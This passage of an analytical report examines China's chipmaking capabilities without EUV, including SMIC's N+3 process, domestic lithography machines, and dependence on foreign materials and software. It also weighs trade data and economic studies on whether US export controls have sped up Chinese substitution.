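| Numerical aperture | 1.35 | 0.33 |
| Smallest pitch in theory | 0.5 × 193 / 1.35 = 71 nm | 0.5 × 13.5 / 0.33 = 20 nm |

In practice, fabs stay somewhat above these limits. *Is SMIC N+3’s Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A’s?* (Ahmad and Wagner, 2026), SemiAnalysis's teardown of Huawei's Kirin 9030 Pro, reports a wire pitch of 80 to 82 nm in layers that SMIC can print with one exposure. But the chip's finest wires have a pitch of 32.5 nm, less than half the theoretical limit for DUV.

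The simplest way past the limit is to split a dense pattern between two masks and expose them in turn, so that the second set of lines falls in the gaps of the first. For its finest wires, SMIC appears to use a more elaborate method called self-aligned quadruple patterning. This method starts by printing ridges at a pitch of about 130 nm, which is easy for a DUV machine, and covering them with a thin film. The next steps are to etch the film away everywhere except on the sides of the ridges, and then to remove the ridges. Each ridge leaves two thin lines, which halves the pitch to 65 nm. A second round halves it to 32.5 nm.

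This produces only long parallel lines, which the fab has to cut into separate wires. The cuts are so close together that they need several more exposures, each with its own mask. For many such layers, an EUV machine can print the lines and gaps together in one exposure.

Every extra pass takes time, needs another mask and alignment, and adds another chance of defects, as Notebookcheck's *Kirin 9030 Pro teardown reveals China's new playbook for advanced chipmaking* explains. Suppose 99% of dies survive each pass and a chip has ten critical layers. Then 90% of dies survive if each layer needs one pass, but 67% survive if each needs four.

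Alignment becomes harder too. Each new pattern lands slightly off the previous one, an error called overlay, which is about 2.5 nm on ASML's best immersion machines. Two independent errors of that size combine to about 3.5 nm, about a third of the roughly 10 nm gaps between SMIC's finest wires.

Quadruple patterning also shifts some of the work from lithography to deposition and etching, because the thickness of the film determines the width of the lines. This helps China, which is stronger in deposition and etching than in lithography.

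### How far SMIC's N+3 process gets

SMIC's N+3 process, which it uses to make the Kirin 9030, is the best evidence of what a fab can do without EUV. Ahmad and Wagner measured its transistor density and estimated what two successors might reach. The density figure for N3P, the TSMC process for Nvidia's Rubin chips, comes from Epoch AI and may have been calculated slightly differently.

| Process | Transistors per mm², millions | Uses EUV |
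|---|---|---|
| TSMC N6 | 107.7 | yes |
| SMIC N+3 | 113.4 | no |
| SMIC N+4 (theoretical) | 137.8 | no |
| SMIC N+5 (theoretical) | 163.6 | no |
| TSMC N3P | about 224 | yes |

N+3 is slightly denser than an older TSMC process that uses EUV, but only half as dense as N3P. Ahmad and Wagner estimate that the theoretical N+4 would be as dense as TSMC's N5, which TSMC used to make Huawei's Kirin 9000 in 2020. N+3 is therefore about 18% less dense than the process available to Huawei six years ago. TechInsights likewise judged N+3 to be significantly less scaled than the 5 nm processes of TSMC and Samsung.

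SMIC's wire pitch of 32.5 nm is tighter than the 36 nm in Intel's Panther Lake processors, which Intel makes on its much newer 18A process. But these wires connect transistors only within one small block of the circuit, and a chip's density also depends on the layers above them.

SMIC also saved space by using only two fins (the thin ridges of silicon that carry the current) in each transistor, which makes the transistors smaller but weaker. The density of N+3 is therefore a poor guide to its speed. Apple's low-power processor core does 20% more integer work than Huawei's fastest core and draws 1 watt instead of 4.5, although some of this difference comes from Apple's better core design.

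SMIC does not publish its yield on N+3. Rajesh Krishnamurthy of TechInsights expected significant yield problems because of the tight wire pitch, according to 3DTested.

Each further step will be harder. To reach N+4, SMIC would have to tighten another layer of wires from 40 to about 35 nm, which would probably need quadruple patterning too. For N+5 it would also have to route power through the back of the wafer, which means thinning the wafer and aligning patterns on both sides. Ahmad and Wagner think that each change is plausible on its own, but that together the changes would cost more and leave less room for error.

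Huawei's own density figures look much better. It counts about 155 million transistors per square millimetre in the Kirin 9030 Pro and 238 million in the stacked Kirin 9050 Pro, according to IT之家's *华为首款“韬定律逻辑折叠”芯片海思麒麟 9050 Pro 裸片显微照首曝*. The second figure is higher than that of TSMC's N3P process, but it divides the number of transistors on two dies by the area of one. An AMD chip due in 2026 would reach 460 million by the same method, whereas Huawei's target for 2031 is 295 million.

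### China's own immersion machines

The main Chinese effort to replace ASML's immersion machines is at Shanghai Aishengna Electronic Technology Group, a state-owned company founded in 2023. It took over teams from the established lithography maker SMEE and from Yuliangsheng, a start-up with links to Huawei. The company has started production and plans to make about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027, according to *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times. ASML shipped 131 immersion machines in 2025, according to HotHardware's *China's New DUV Lithography Machines Mark A Major Shift*.

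The Chinese machine reportedly prints 28 nm-class features in one exposure and can reach 7 nm with repeated patterning. Aishengna has not published the machine's speed or overlay accuracy. The Financial Times compared an earlier Yuliangsheng machine, which SMIC began testing in 2025, with a model that ASML introduced in 2008, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (2026).

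Sources disagree about whether Aishengna has delivered any lithography machines. DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) reported in July that the company had delivered its first five and that fabs were testing them. In *China's EUV technology 'at a similar stage to ASML in 2004'*, Tom's Hardware doubts that any have shipped, because it found none of the usual evidence, such as purchasing records or test results. SMEE presented an immersion machine in 2023, and there is still no sign that a fab uses it in production.

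Even if the deliveries are real, machines that arrived in mid-2026 would start regular production in mid-2028 at the earliest. A fab needs about a year to learn a new machine's faults and adjust its recipes, and at least another year to approve it for a single layer of a chip. According to *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026), the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expected in June 2026 that Chinese immersion machines would reach commercial scale only in the mid-2030s. The five test machines reported in July are far from that scale, though the article presents the news as an embarrassment for the forecast.

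A rough calculation suggests that the number of machines may matter less than their quality. If each advanced wafer needs 50 immersion exposures and SMIC processes 60,000 such wafers a month, as Patel and colleagues expected for 2026, SMIC would need 3 million exposures a month. ASML's fastest immersion machine handles 330 wafers an hour. At 70% of that speed, it would do about 170,000 exposures a month, so SMIC would need 18 machines, or 36 Chinese machines if those were half as fast. The 25 that Aishengna plans to build by the end of 2027 could therefore do more than two thirds of the work if they were accurate and reliable enough, but Hua Hong and CXMT also expect to get some of them.

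Accuracy is the harder problem. Analysts at JP Morgan, quoted by The Straits Times, say that volume production depends on yield, overlay (how accurately a chip's layers line up), speed and reliability over thousands of wafers. A fab can use a less accurate machine for a chip's coarser layers, so Chinese machines will probably be used in production for those layers first.

The machines also depend on foreign parts. Tom's Hardware reports that many critical components come from Japan, and that delays at Japanese suppliers limited production in 2026 to about five machines. Replacing ASML's machines with these would leave China dependent on Japan, whose suppliers Washington can restrict by agreement with Tokyo. CSET had recommended export controls on such components, including light sources for immersion machines.

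China is much further along with simpler lithography machines. SMEE says its dry machines, which have no water layer and print coarser patterns, have processed more than 10 million wafers in Chinese fabs and are available over 92% of the time, according to Global Times' *China’s SMEE displays next-generation dry lithography platform at CIIE*. In December 2025, SMEE agreed to build the government a scanner with a specified overlay error of 15 nm. That is accurate enough for coarse layers, but at a wire pitch of 32.5 nm, a 15 nm error would put a cut almost halfway to the next wire.

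### The EUV prototype

China also has a prototype EUV machine. Reuters reported in December 2025 that engineers had finished it in a Shenzhen laboratory early that year, and that it produced EUV light but had not yet made a chip. According to heise online's *China is said to have a functioning EUV lithography system*, the engineers used reverse engineering and parts from ASML's machines, with help from former ASML employees working under false names. These reportedly included Lin Nan, ASML's former head of light source technology.

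More than 3,000 researchers reportedly work on the programme, which Huawei coordinates. The government wants it to produce chips by 2028, but Reuters' sources considered 2030 more realistic. Huawei's Richard Yu confirmed in October 2026 that China was developing EUV machines but gave no date, according to *Китай разрабатывает передовой EUV-литограф* (2026).

More is publicly known about the light source than about any other part. ASML's source fires laser pulses at about 60,000 tiny drops of tin a second, turning each drop into a plasma that gives off EUV light. A more powerful source lets the machine expose more wafers an hour.

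| EUV light source | Power | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| ASML | 1,000 W | demonstration |
| ASML | 600 W | industrial use |
| Harbin Institute of Technology | about 100 W | research |
| Langdao Silex, low-power model | over 15 W | prototype shown in October 2026 |

Bits&Chips expects ASML's 1,000-watt source to eventually allow 400 to 500 wafers an hour. If speed rises in proportion to power, a 100-watt source would allow 40 to 50 wafers an hour, and a 15-watt source would allow six to eight.

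Langdao Silex, a start-up founded in 2024 by researchers from Tsinghua University, says that its EUV light source can run for more than 100 hours without stopping and that 90% of its parts are Chinese. The company expects to reach volume production in three to five years, according to *Китай впервые показал прототип собственного источника EUV-излучения для передовой литографии* (2026). It also has a more powerful design, but has so far shown only that the principle works.

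A lithography machine also needs much more than a working light source. EUV light does not pass through glass, so the machine has to guide it with extremely smooth mirrors. It also has to operate in a vacuum and move the mask and wafer with nanometre accuracy. Notebookcheck reports that the Shenzhen prototype trails ASML's machines in precision optics. The Harbin group makes its plasma with an electric discharge. According to TechInsights' *China's EUV "DeepSeek Moment"*, the only EUV machine ever delivered with a source of that type went to imec, a Belgian research centre, in 2011.

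ASML started its EUV programme in 1997, according to its *Making EUV*. An early prototype in 2006 took 23 hours to expose one wafer, and the machines were not ready for volume production until about 12 years later. Chinese engineers could develop EUV machines faster because they know which approach works and have ASML parts to study. But ASML had help from Zeiss and many other specialist suppliers, most of which the Chinese programme has to replace.

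South Korean researchers interviewed for *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) doubt that China can build a commercially useful EUV machine within ten years. One of them, Ahn Jin-ho, suspects that China publicises prototypes partly to persuade Washington that export restrictions are pointless. That might explain the Langdao Silex announcement, but not the Shenzhen prototype, which its builders tried to keep secret. According to VietTimes' *Trung Quốc hé lộ “trái tim” của cỗ máy EUV*, ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, also says China has a very long way to go, though he has a commercial interest in saying so.

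### Etching, deposition and other machines

The share of equipment that Chinese fabs buy from Chinese suppliers rose from about 10% to 35% in the three years to 2025, but it varies widely by manufacturing step. The table's figures come from China's semiconductor industry association and probably count machines, since the Chinese share by value is lower. A dash means there is no comparable figure.

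| Step | Leading foreign suppliers | Chinese suppliers | Domestic share of purchases, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lithography | ASML, Nikon, Canon | SMEE, Aishengna | 18% |
| Etching | Lam Research, Tokyo Electron, Applied Materials | AMEC, Naura | over 40% |
| Deposition | Applied Materials, Lam Research, Tokyo Electron | Naura, Piotech | over 40% |
| Inspection and measurement | KLA | YuweiTek, SiCarrier | 25% |
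| Ion implantation | Applied Materials, Axcelis | Hwatsing | – |
| Coating and developing photoresist | Tokyo Electron, Screen | Kingsemi | – |

These shares cover fabs of all kinds, and the Chinese machines are mostly in the less advanced ones. Nearly all of the 18% in lithography consists of machines for older processes and for packaging. According to CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*, the gains in etching and deposition probably reflect older processes too. The paper reports that Naura supplies 60% of the furnaces that SMIC uses to oxidise and treat wafers in its 28 nm production.

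Etching is probably where Chinese machines are most competitive. AMEC's etching machines are close to the cutting edge, and a Chinese memory maker uses Naura's to make advanced chips, according to China Daily. But a fab needs a good machine for every step. AMEC says its products cover 30% of the categories of chipmaking equipment, and it hopes to cover 60% of the high-end categories within five to ten years. Tom's Hardware's *China injects tens of billions of dollars in chipmaking tools* concludes that Chinese machines cannot yet replace American and European ones on advanced processes.

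Inspection is a more serious weakness than its 25% share suggests. Inspection machines find defects and check whether each pattern is in the right place. Patterning a layer four times requires more checks than exposing it once, so SMIC's way of avoiding EUV increases its need for the kind of machines that the American company KLA sells.

Ion implanters fire charged atoms into silicon to change how well it conducts electricity. TrendForce's *Breakthroughs Still Needed in Critical Equipment* (2025) listed them, along with lithography machines, as a remaining bottleneck. Hwatsing exhibited a medium-current implanter at a trade show in October 2026, but that does not prove that fabs use it.

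In March 2026, senior figures from the Chinese companies SMIC, YMTC and Naura called their country's chip industry "small, fragmented, and weak" and asked for a national effort to build an alternative to ASML (Tom's Hardware, *China's top chip execs claim ASML alternative 'small, fragmented, and weak'*). They were arguing for more state support, so they had a reason to stress the problems.

### Foreign sales, servicing and the half-domestic rule

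Foreign toolmakers still sell a lot to China, but less than before. China's share of ASML's system sales fell from 41% in 2024 to 33% in 2025 and about 20% in 2026. Applied Materials expects to lose $600 million to $710 million of Chinese revenue in its current financial year. Chinese fabs bought unusually many machines in 2023 and 2024, and ASML's sales elsewhere have since grown, so the fall in China's share does not show that Chinese fabs have found replacements.

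The Chinese government is trying to speed up the switch to domestic equipment. Since the end of 2025, fabs have had to buy at least half of the equipment for new capacity from Chinese suppliers, Tom's Hardware reports. This gives Chinese toolmakers customers who might otherwise have bought better foreign machines, and who can do the testing that toolmakers need to improve their products. If the share is measured by number of machines, a fab could meet the rule by buying Chinese furnaces, etchers and cleaning equipment while still using ASML's lithography. This would be harder if the share is measured by spending, because lithography machines are among the most expensive in the fab.

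The half-domestic rule does not help with machines already installed, which need spare parts and regular maintenance. The MATCH Act, as introduced in Congress, would ban selling immersion machines to five leading Chinese chipmakers and servicing the machines they already have. It would give the Netherlands and Japan 150 days to adopt similar rules. A servicing ban would threaten production of every advanced chip China now makes, including those made on N+3.

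Chinese fabs have been preparing for the loss of ASML's support by hiring independent engineers and buying spare parts on the grey market to repair older ASML machines. A fab can also take parts from one machine to keep another running, though this reduces its capacity. Keeping the alignment accurate enough for quadruple patterning would be harder, because it depends on regular calibration and ASML knows the machines best.

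According to Ahmad and Wagner, SMIC is licensing its N+2 and N+3 processes to Hua Hong at the Chinese government's direction. This would make restrictions on SMIC alone less damaging, but Hua Hong needs the same kinds of foreign machines.

### Design software

Synopsys and Cadence sell programs for nearly every stage of designing a chip, including checking whether signals will arrive on time. The programs work together, and TSMC tests them on each new process before designers start using it. Chinese companies such as Empyrean sell programs for parts of this work but do not yet offer a full set for designing advanced chips.

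US sanctions have kept Huawei from buying the latest American chip-design software for years, but it has still designed several phone processors for SMIC's N+2 and N+3 processes. Huawei, SMIC and Chinese universities built their own design tools. Researchers at Peking University recently announced a prototype tool for LogicFolding chips, which need software that can plan one circuit across two dies.

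The Kirin 9030 may show a drawback of this approach. Chip designers build circuits from a library of standard blocks. TSMC's N6 process has a dense library and a faster one, which designers can mix on the same chip. Ahmad and Wagner found only the dense kind in the Kirin 9030. They suspect SMIC offers less choice because it has fewer customers and Chinese design software is more limited.

Other Chinese chip designers probably depend on American software more than Huawei does. TSMC makes Xiaomi's Xring O1 on its 3 nm process, and designing a chip for that process requires software that TSMC supports. Most of these companies had no reason to develop replacements before American software sales stopped for six weeks in 2025.

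### Photoresist, masks and wafers

Photoresist may be China's most dangerous dependence among materials. Chinese suppliers have less than 1% of the market for the type used in immersion DUV (James, 2026, *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV*). Japanese companies such as JSR lead this market. Sources at SMIC and Hua Hong told China Daily that Chinese producers were making significant progress. One of these producers, Nata, said it had maintained a stable supply in 2025, though its sales are still tiny.

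Replacing a photoresist takes time even when a Chinese alternative exists. A fab adjusts its exposure and etching to one resist, so it has to test everything again if it switches. Photoresist also spoils, usually within about a year, so a fab cannot rely on a long-lasting stockpile as Huawei did with foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which lasted into a second year.

Chinese companies are also working on resists for finer patterns. According to Tom's Hardware, a subsidiary of SiCarrier has filed patents on tin-oxide resists for features of 3 to 50 nm, similar to those JSR makes for EUV. The patents mention DUV and electron beams but not EUV. They are evidence of research but don't show that the subsidiary has a product.

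Masks are less of a problem because SMIC makes many of its own. But it still needs mask blanks, the coated plates on which it writes the pattern, and the Japanese company Hoya leads that market. Quadruple patterning requires more masks, and so more blanks.

Two Japanese companies, Shin-Etsu and Sumco, are the largest makers of silicon wafers. Chinese companies make wafers too. Wafers keep much longer than photoresist, so a fab can stockpile them. Lee notes that China also imports high-purity quartz, one of the raw materials, mainly from countries such as the United States and Germany.

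Japan can disrupt advanced Chinese production about as much as the Netherlands can, because it supplies photoresist, most of the machines that apply it, mask blanks, and parts for the lithography machines that are supposed to replace ASML's.

### How soon a cut would be felt

The next table estimates what would happen if foreign suppliers stopped selling one input while everything else continued. Chinese fabs do not publish their stocks of photoresist or spare parts, so the timings are rough.

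| Input cut off | Likely effect | When |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers who install machines | new lines with foreign machines stop short of full production | within weeks |
| Photoresist for immersion DUV | nearly all advanced production stops | within a year |
| Parts and service for ASML machines | advanced output falls and yields get worse | within a year |
| New immersion machines | advanced capacity stops growing | within a year |
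| Etching and deposition machines | older fabs mostly keep expanding; advanced ones slow down | within a year |
| American design software | new designs take longer or perform worse | at the next process node |
| EUV machines | SMIC stays well behind TSMC in density | already happening |

The effect of a foreign supply cutoff is best documented for new production lines, because Fujian Jinhua faced one in 2018. YMTC's experience in 2022 suggests that an established fab would not stop within weeks.

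The estimate for photoresist is less certain because it assumes that Chinese producers could replace only a small part of the supply in time. That seems likely given their market share, but they might manage more if fabs accepted lower yields, and smugglers might bring in some of the rest. Photoresist is harder to smuggle than chips, though, because fabs constantly need fresh supplies and many types must stay cold.

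A cutoff of design software would also do harm sooner than shown in the table if licences ran out, since companies usually buy them for a few years at a time. Fabs could keep making existing chips, because manufacturing a finished design requires no further design software.

Without foreign service, SMIC would want Chinese immersion machines sooner, but Aishengna needs Japanese parts to build them and SMIC needs Japanese photoresist to use them. If Japan joined the cutoff, SMIC would lose its main supply and much of its backup at once.

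## Has China become less dependent since 2018, and did the restrictions cause it?

Since 2018 China has become less dependent on foreign suppliers for older types of chips, phone components and some chipmaking machines, even though its spending on imported chips has more than doubled. US restrictions probably sped up the change by making Chinese companies willing to buy from domestic suppliers they had avoided. But China began trying to replace foreign chips years before the restrictions, and it has made the least progress on the technologies that the United States and its allies restrict most tightly.

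### Chip imports and exports

China imported 417.6 billion chips in 2018 and paid $312 billion for them, according to 中国电子报 (2019), a Chinese electronics newspaper. The table gives monthly averages so that partial years can be compared with full ones. A dash means no figure.

| Period | Imports, $ billion a month | Exports, $ billion a month |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 26.0 | – |
| 2019 | – | 8.5 |
| 2022 | 34.7 | 12.8 |
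| 2023 | 29.1 | 11.3 |
| Jan–Aug 2024 | 30.7 | 13.0 |
| Jan–Jul 2025 | 32.7 | 15.5 |
| Jan–Mar 2026 | 42.7 | 24.2 |
| Jan–Oct 2026 | about 55 | 34.2 |

The export figures up to 2023 come from TrendForce (2025), and the 2022 import figure comes from Statista's *Import value of integrated circuits (IC) in China*. The 2023 import figure is the sum of that year's exports and the $213 billion deficit in Statista's *Trade deficit of integrated circuits (IC) in China from 2014 to 2023* (2024). The next three rows are based on monthly customs data in the 2024, 2025 and 2026 editions of *中国芯片产品贸易月度监测报告*, from a university laboratory in Beijing (对外经济贸易大学数字经济实验室).

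The import figure in the last row is an estimate. China imported $2.74 trillion of goods from January to October 2026, and an analyst quoted in 聯合新聞網's *陸貿易順差又站上兆美元 與外貿夥伴緊張關係恐加劇* says chips now make up about 20% of imports, which gives chip imports of about $550 billion. Applying the reported 65% growth to the monthly average for early 2025 gives a similar figure, $540 billion.

Most of the recent increase in chip imports comes from memory chips. In the first quarter of 2026, China's memory imports rose by 173% from a year earlier, while imports of processors and controllers rose by 3.7%. Chip imports grew by 45% overall, but by about 7% excluding memory. Export data show how much of this growth comes from higher prices. In September 2026, China exported only 1% more chips than a year earlier, but their value rose by 136%, according to Sabah's *Çin’in çip ihracatında dikkat çeken artış!*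 (2026). Industry insiders cited in City News Service's *September Surge* (2026) attribute the rise in value mainly to higher memory prices.

Counting chips instead of dollars removes the effect of prices but creates a worse problem, because an Nvidia H200 then counts the same as a power chip that sells for a few cents. China made 497.6 billion chips between January and October 2026, according to IT之家's *工信部：2026 年 1-10 月规上电子信息制造业利润总额 1.1253 万亿元，同比翻倍* (2026). That is more than the country imported in all of 2018, but it does not mean China could have done without those imports.

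### Why trade figures are a poor measure of dependence

Many imported chips leave China again inside finished products. China exported $758.3 billion of electronics in 2025, according to Caixin's *Chips Drive China's Electronics Exports* (2026). If a factory in Shenzhen puts a $50 Qualcomm processor into a phone and ships the phone to Germany, customs officials record a $50 chip import, though nobody in China will use the chip. The factory still depends on Qualcomm to make the sale. But if the phone company moved assembly to India, China's chip imports would fall without a Chinese chip replacing a foreign one.

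A fall in imports can also mean that Chinese companies lost access to chips they still wanted. Imports fell by about 16% in 2023, the first full year of the controls on AI chips. World chip sales fell by 8.2% that year, according to 陳 on the Taiwanese financial news site 鉅亨網, so a weak market explains part of the drop. The import total does not show how much of the rest came from substitution, blocked sales or companies using up their stocks.

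Import figures by country omit most of the American role in China's chip supply. Taiwan and South Korea supplied 57% of China's chip imports in 2018 and 60% in the first quarter of 2026, while the United States directly supplied 4% in 2018 and 8% in 2026. Yet North American companies account for more than half of world chip sales. A Qualcomm processor made by TSMC counts as a Taiwanese import, and Samsung's memory counts as South Korean even though Samsung makes it with American machines.

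The American share may have doubled without any change in where chips are made. Imports from Malaysia fell by 86% in the year to early 2026, while those from the United States, Ireland and Israel each rose by about 160% to 170%. Chipmakers cannot move production that quickly. More likely, importers began to declare the country where a fab made the chip instead of the one where a plant packaged it. Intel, for example, has fabs in the United States, Ireland and Israel and packages chips in Malaysia.

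Trade data also leave out smuggled chips and rented computing power, which together probably give Chinese companies more AI computing power than legal imports do.

### How self-sufficient is China in chips?

TechInsights estimated China's chip self-sufficiency rate, which compares the chips China makes with the chips it uses, at 23.3% for 2023. CSIS reports that domestic chips accounted for about 30% of Chinese consumption in 2025. The government's target for the end of that year was 70%. Chinese suppliers of chipmaking equipment exceeded their target of 30% of the domestic market, reaching 35%.

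The two rates for chips may not be comparable, because each rate depends heavily on what counts as a Chinese chip. Suppose manufacturers in China buy $100 worth of chips. Chinese-owned fabs made $12 worth to Chinese designs, and foreign-owned fabs in China made another $12 worth to foreign designs. TSMC made $10 worth in Taiwan for Chinese designers, and foreign companies designed and made the rest outside China.

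| A chip counts as Chinese if | Self-sufficiency rate |
|---|---|
| a fab in China made it | 24% |
| a Chinese-owned fab made it | 12% |
| a Chinese company designed it | 22% |

The middle rate is the best guide to what China would have left after a supply cut. Foreign-owned fabs in China need American approval each year to keep equipping their production lines, and a Chinese chip designer can lose access to TSMC within months, as Huawei did in 2020. Even the middle rate doesn't account for Chinese-owned fabs' reliance on foreign machines and materials.

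Foreign-owned plants account for a large part of China's chip production, especially of memory. Shaanxi province, where Samsung has a large flash memory plant, exported $10.9 billion worth of chips in the first quarter of 2026. Anhui and Hubei, the home provinces of the Chinese memory makers CXMT and YMTC, together exported $4.7 billion. Other companies also export chips from these provinces, so the comparison is rough. But chip exports from Anhui and Hubei grew faster than Shaanxi's, more than tripling in a year, which suggests that the Chinese memory makers are catching up.

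An average rate also mixes chips that are easy to replace with chips that are not. CSIS reports that China now has about half of the world's capacity for chips made on older processes. Its position in advanced chips is much weaker. 陳 reports that Wei Shaojun, who heads the chip design branch of China's semiconductor industry association, has said that communications and consumer chips make up over two thirds of Chinese sales and computer chips less than 11%. Internationally, computer chips make up about 25% of sales. China could therefore raise its self-sufficiency rate considerably by replacing more imports of cheap chips while still lacking high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and AI processors.

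### Evidence that the restrictions sped up substitution

The best argument that the controls accelerated substitution is that Chinese buyers changed their behaviour afterwards. According to CSIS, the government had pressed companies for decades to buy Chinese chips, with disappointing results, because foreign chips were generally better. Chinese toolmakers had only about 10 to 15% of their home market before the controls tightened, despite heavy state support since 2014, and have more than doubled their share since. American toolmakers told CSIS in 2025 that Chinese customers were designing new production lines without their equipment, which kept sales growth well below what it would otherwise have been.

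This timing fits the theory but does not rule out other causes. The Chinese government also put more pressure on buyers. In 2024 it reportedly told telecom operators to remove all foreign chips from their networks by 2027. Such orders could be a response to the controls, or the government might have issued them anyway. CSIS also links a 9.8% fall in China's chip output in 2022 to the controls, but the controls began only in October of that year, so they cannot explain most of the fall.

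Comparing Huawei with Xiaomi gives more convincing evidence that the restrictions had an effect. Both phone companies operate under the same industrial policy and can buy from the same Chinese suppliers, but only Huawei lost access to TSMC and had to turn to SMIC for its processors. Subsidies alone cannot explain that difference. The restrictions made Huawei switch, which gave SMIC a large customer for a process that companies with a free choice would have avoided.

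The stock market offers weaker evidence. In a Morgan Stanley count of 229 Shanghai listings, companies working on technologies that foreign suppliers control made up about one in five listings in 2026, up from fewer than one in ten in 2022. This shows that investors and regulators now favour such companies, but a company can list years before it has a competitive product. The numbers are also small. If the listings were spread evenly over five years, the number of these companies listing each year would have risen from about four to nine. Because the comparison starts in 2022, it also doesn't show whether the share was already rising before the broad controls.

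Chinese commentators name several causes. An expert quoted in Global Times' *Chinese chip firms release strong profit forecasts for 2025* (2026) credits demand, policy support and the market space that US restrictions opened for Chinese firms. All three probably contributed, but this explanation doesn't establish how much each did.

### Evidence that China was already on this path

China launched its largest effort to build a domestic chip industry in 2014 and 2015, several years before the ZTE ban. Its national chip fund raised $22 billion in 2014, $29 billion in 2019 and $47.5 billion in 2024, according to Defence24's *Why have US chip export controls failed?* The rounds grew after the restrictions began, which supports the idea that the controls spurred spending. But the rounds also came five years apart, which is consistent with a regular funding cycle.

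The industry was also growing fast before Huawei lost any suppliers, with sales up 20.7% in 2018, according to 中国电子报. In 2025 the combined revenue of 128 chip companies on Shanghai's STAR Market rose by 25%, according to Xinhua Finance's *128 Semiconductor Companies on STAR Market Post Combined Revenue* (2026). The two figures cover different sets of companies, and 25% growth is harder to achieve from a larger base, but they do not suggest a sharp acceleration.

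China has made the least progress in replacing foreign technology where US restrictions are tightest. BOE's screens and Chinese-made older chips are competitive, and Chinese etching machines are close, but Chinese HBM and advanced lithography remain far behind. This is the opposite of what we would expect if the restrictions were the main cause of substitution. The comparison is not entirely fair, however, because the United States chose to restrict technologies that are hard to replace. EUV machines are an attractive target for controls because they are difficult to make, which is also why China does not yet have a working substitute.

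Tight restrictions can also make substitution harder by taking away the tools and skills it requires. The different outcomes at Fujian Jinhua and CXMT fit this pattern, since CXMT stayed off the Entity List and could keep buying American machines.

These findings are compatible if the threat of restrictions encourages substitution more than the restrictions themselves do. A Chinese fab that makes older chips can still legally buy many American etching machines, but it may choose a Chinese machine in case Washington later blocks spare parts. The Chinese toolmaker then gains a customer while it can still buy foreign components and study foreign products. That would explain why substitution has moved fastest in goods that China can still import.

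### What economists have measured

An October 2026 National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) working paper by Jingting Fan, Kyle Handley and Nuno Limão compares controls imposed by the United States alone with those imposed jointly by several countries. Market Business News reports that the economists combine US licensing data and product classifications with a model of production and trade, then compare both kinds of restriction with a simulated world without special controls on adversaries. Joint controls reduce the targeted countries' imports of controlled goods substantially more than US controls alone, because buyers have fewer alternative suppliers.

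The economists also find that controls make the affected goods more costly to export, but less so between countries that coordinate their controls. They estimate from their model that exporting these goods costs about 16% to 34% more (15 to 29 log points) between countries that don't coordinate than between countries that do. These percentages are differences in export costs, not tariff rates or falls in shipments. An earlier paper by Fan, Handley and Limão (2026) found that countries in the same control groups traded more with each other between 1965 and 2010, by about as much as if they had a preferential trade agreement.

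The NBER paper measures imports of controlled goods, which fall whether the buyer goes without or finds a domestic supplier, so it does not settle whether controls backfire. Its result also does not apply directly to the current controls on China, which US allies have joined only in part. As War on the Rocks notes, Japan and the Netherlands never matched some US measures, such as the ban on citizens working in advanced Chinese fabs.

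Chinese buyers appear to have replaced some US suppliers with other foreign ones. *Throwing sand in the chips* (Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino, 2026), a study by the European Commission's research centre, matched US restrictions on chip products with monthly trade data from several exporting countries. US chip exports fell after the restrictions, while exports of chipmaking equipment from the EU, Japan and Singapore rose. The switch was probably smaller than it looks, because American toolmakers also ship from Singapore and some Chinese fabs were stockpiling before allied controls took effect.

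These studies suggest that the United States faces a dilemma. If it acts alone, Chinese buyers can often turn to Japanese or European suppliers, so the restrictions do little harm to China and bring Chinese suppliers few new customers. If its allies join in, the restrictions do more harm but also leave a larger market to Chinese suppliers.

Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa (2026) note in *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* that there is little evidence on how controls affect the finances of the companies they target. The paper uses a large database of company accounts to compare how targeted and untargeted companies changed over the same period, a method called difference-in-differences. For example, if sales grew by 2% at companies on the Entity List and by 10% at similar companies not on it, the estimated effect would be an eight-percentage-point reduction in sales growth.

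This method works best when the restrictions do not affect the comparison group, but in China they often do. If customers leave a listed chipmaker for an unlisted Chinese rival, the rival's growth makes the damage to the listed company look larger, even though China as a whole may have lost little. So even a precise estimate of the harm to listed companies would not show whether the country had become more or less dependent.

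US controls also cost American exporters sales. The US Census Bureau working paper *CTRL+EXP+DEL* finds that the share of US exports subject to controls doubled between 2010 and 2024. It uses the 2014 restrictions on Russia as a natural experiment and finds that American companies became less likely to sell the targeted goods there. China is a much larger market than Russia for chips and chipmaking tools, so losing sales in China may also leave American suppliers with less money for research.

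### Keep selling or keep denying?

Nvidia's Jensen Huang and others argue that the United States should keep selling to China so that it remains dependent. Defence24 adds that such dependence is most useful if Washington saves it for a real crisis. It argues that the gradual restrictions since 2018 exposed China's weaknesses and gave it years to prepare, whereas a sudden, complete cutoff would have left it little time to adapt. Huawei's stockpiling after the ZTE ban supports part of this argument.

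This strategy requires the Chinese government to let companies stay dependent, which is unlikely given its self-sufficiency targets since 2015 and its own limits on Nvidia imports. Washington would also have to be willing to use its leverage in a crisis, even though China could respond by cutting off rare earths. In the meantime, China could use every chip it bought.

Supporters of denial care more about what China can do with the chips now. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025) recounts that Jake Sullivan, national security adviser under President Biden, described export controls as a way to "impose costs on adversaries". In their view, it matters little if controls encourage substitution, as long as the Chinese substitutes are worse and arrive late. SMIC's best process is still less dense than the one TSMC was using for Huawei in 2020, which suggests that the controls have achieved this for advanced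 chips so far. The controls have been less successful where China still had foreign machines.

CSIS is closer to the critics, arguing that any short-term advantage from the controls may not last and that the controls may achieve what decades of Chinese industrial policy could not. Wessner (2026) takes a middle position in *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition*, also published by CSIS. He thinks controls can delay China but cannot secure a lasting American lead, and he recommends combining targeted restrictions with sustained investment in American innovation.

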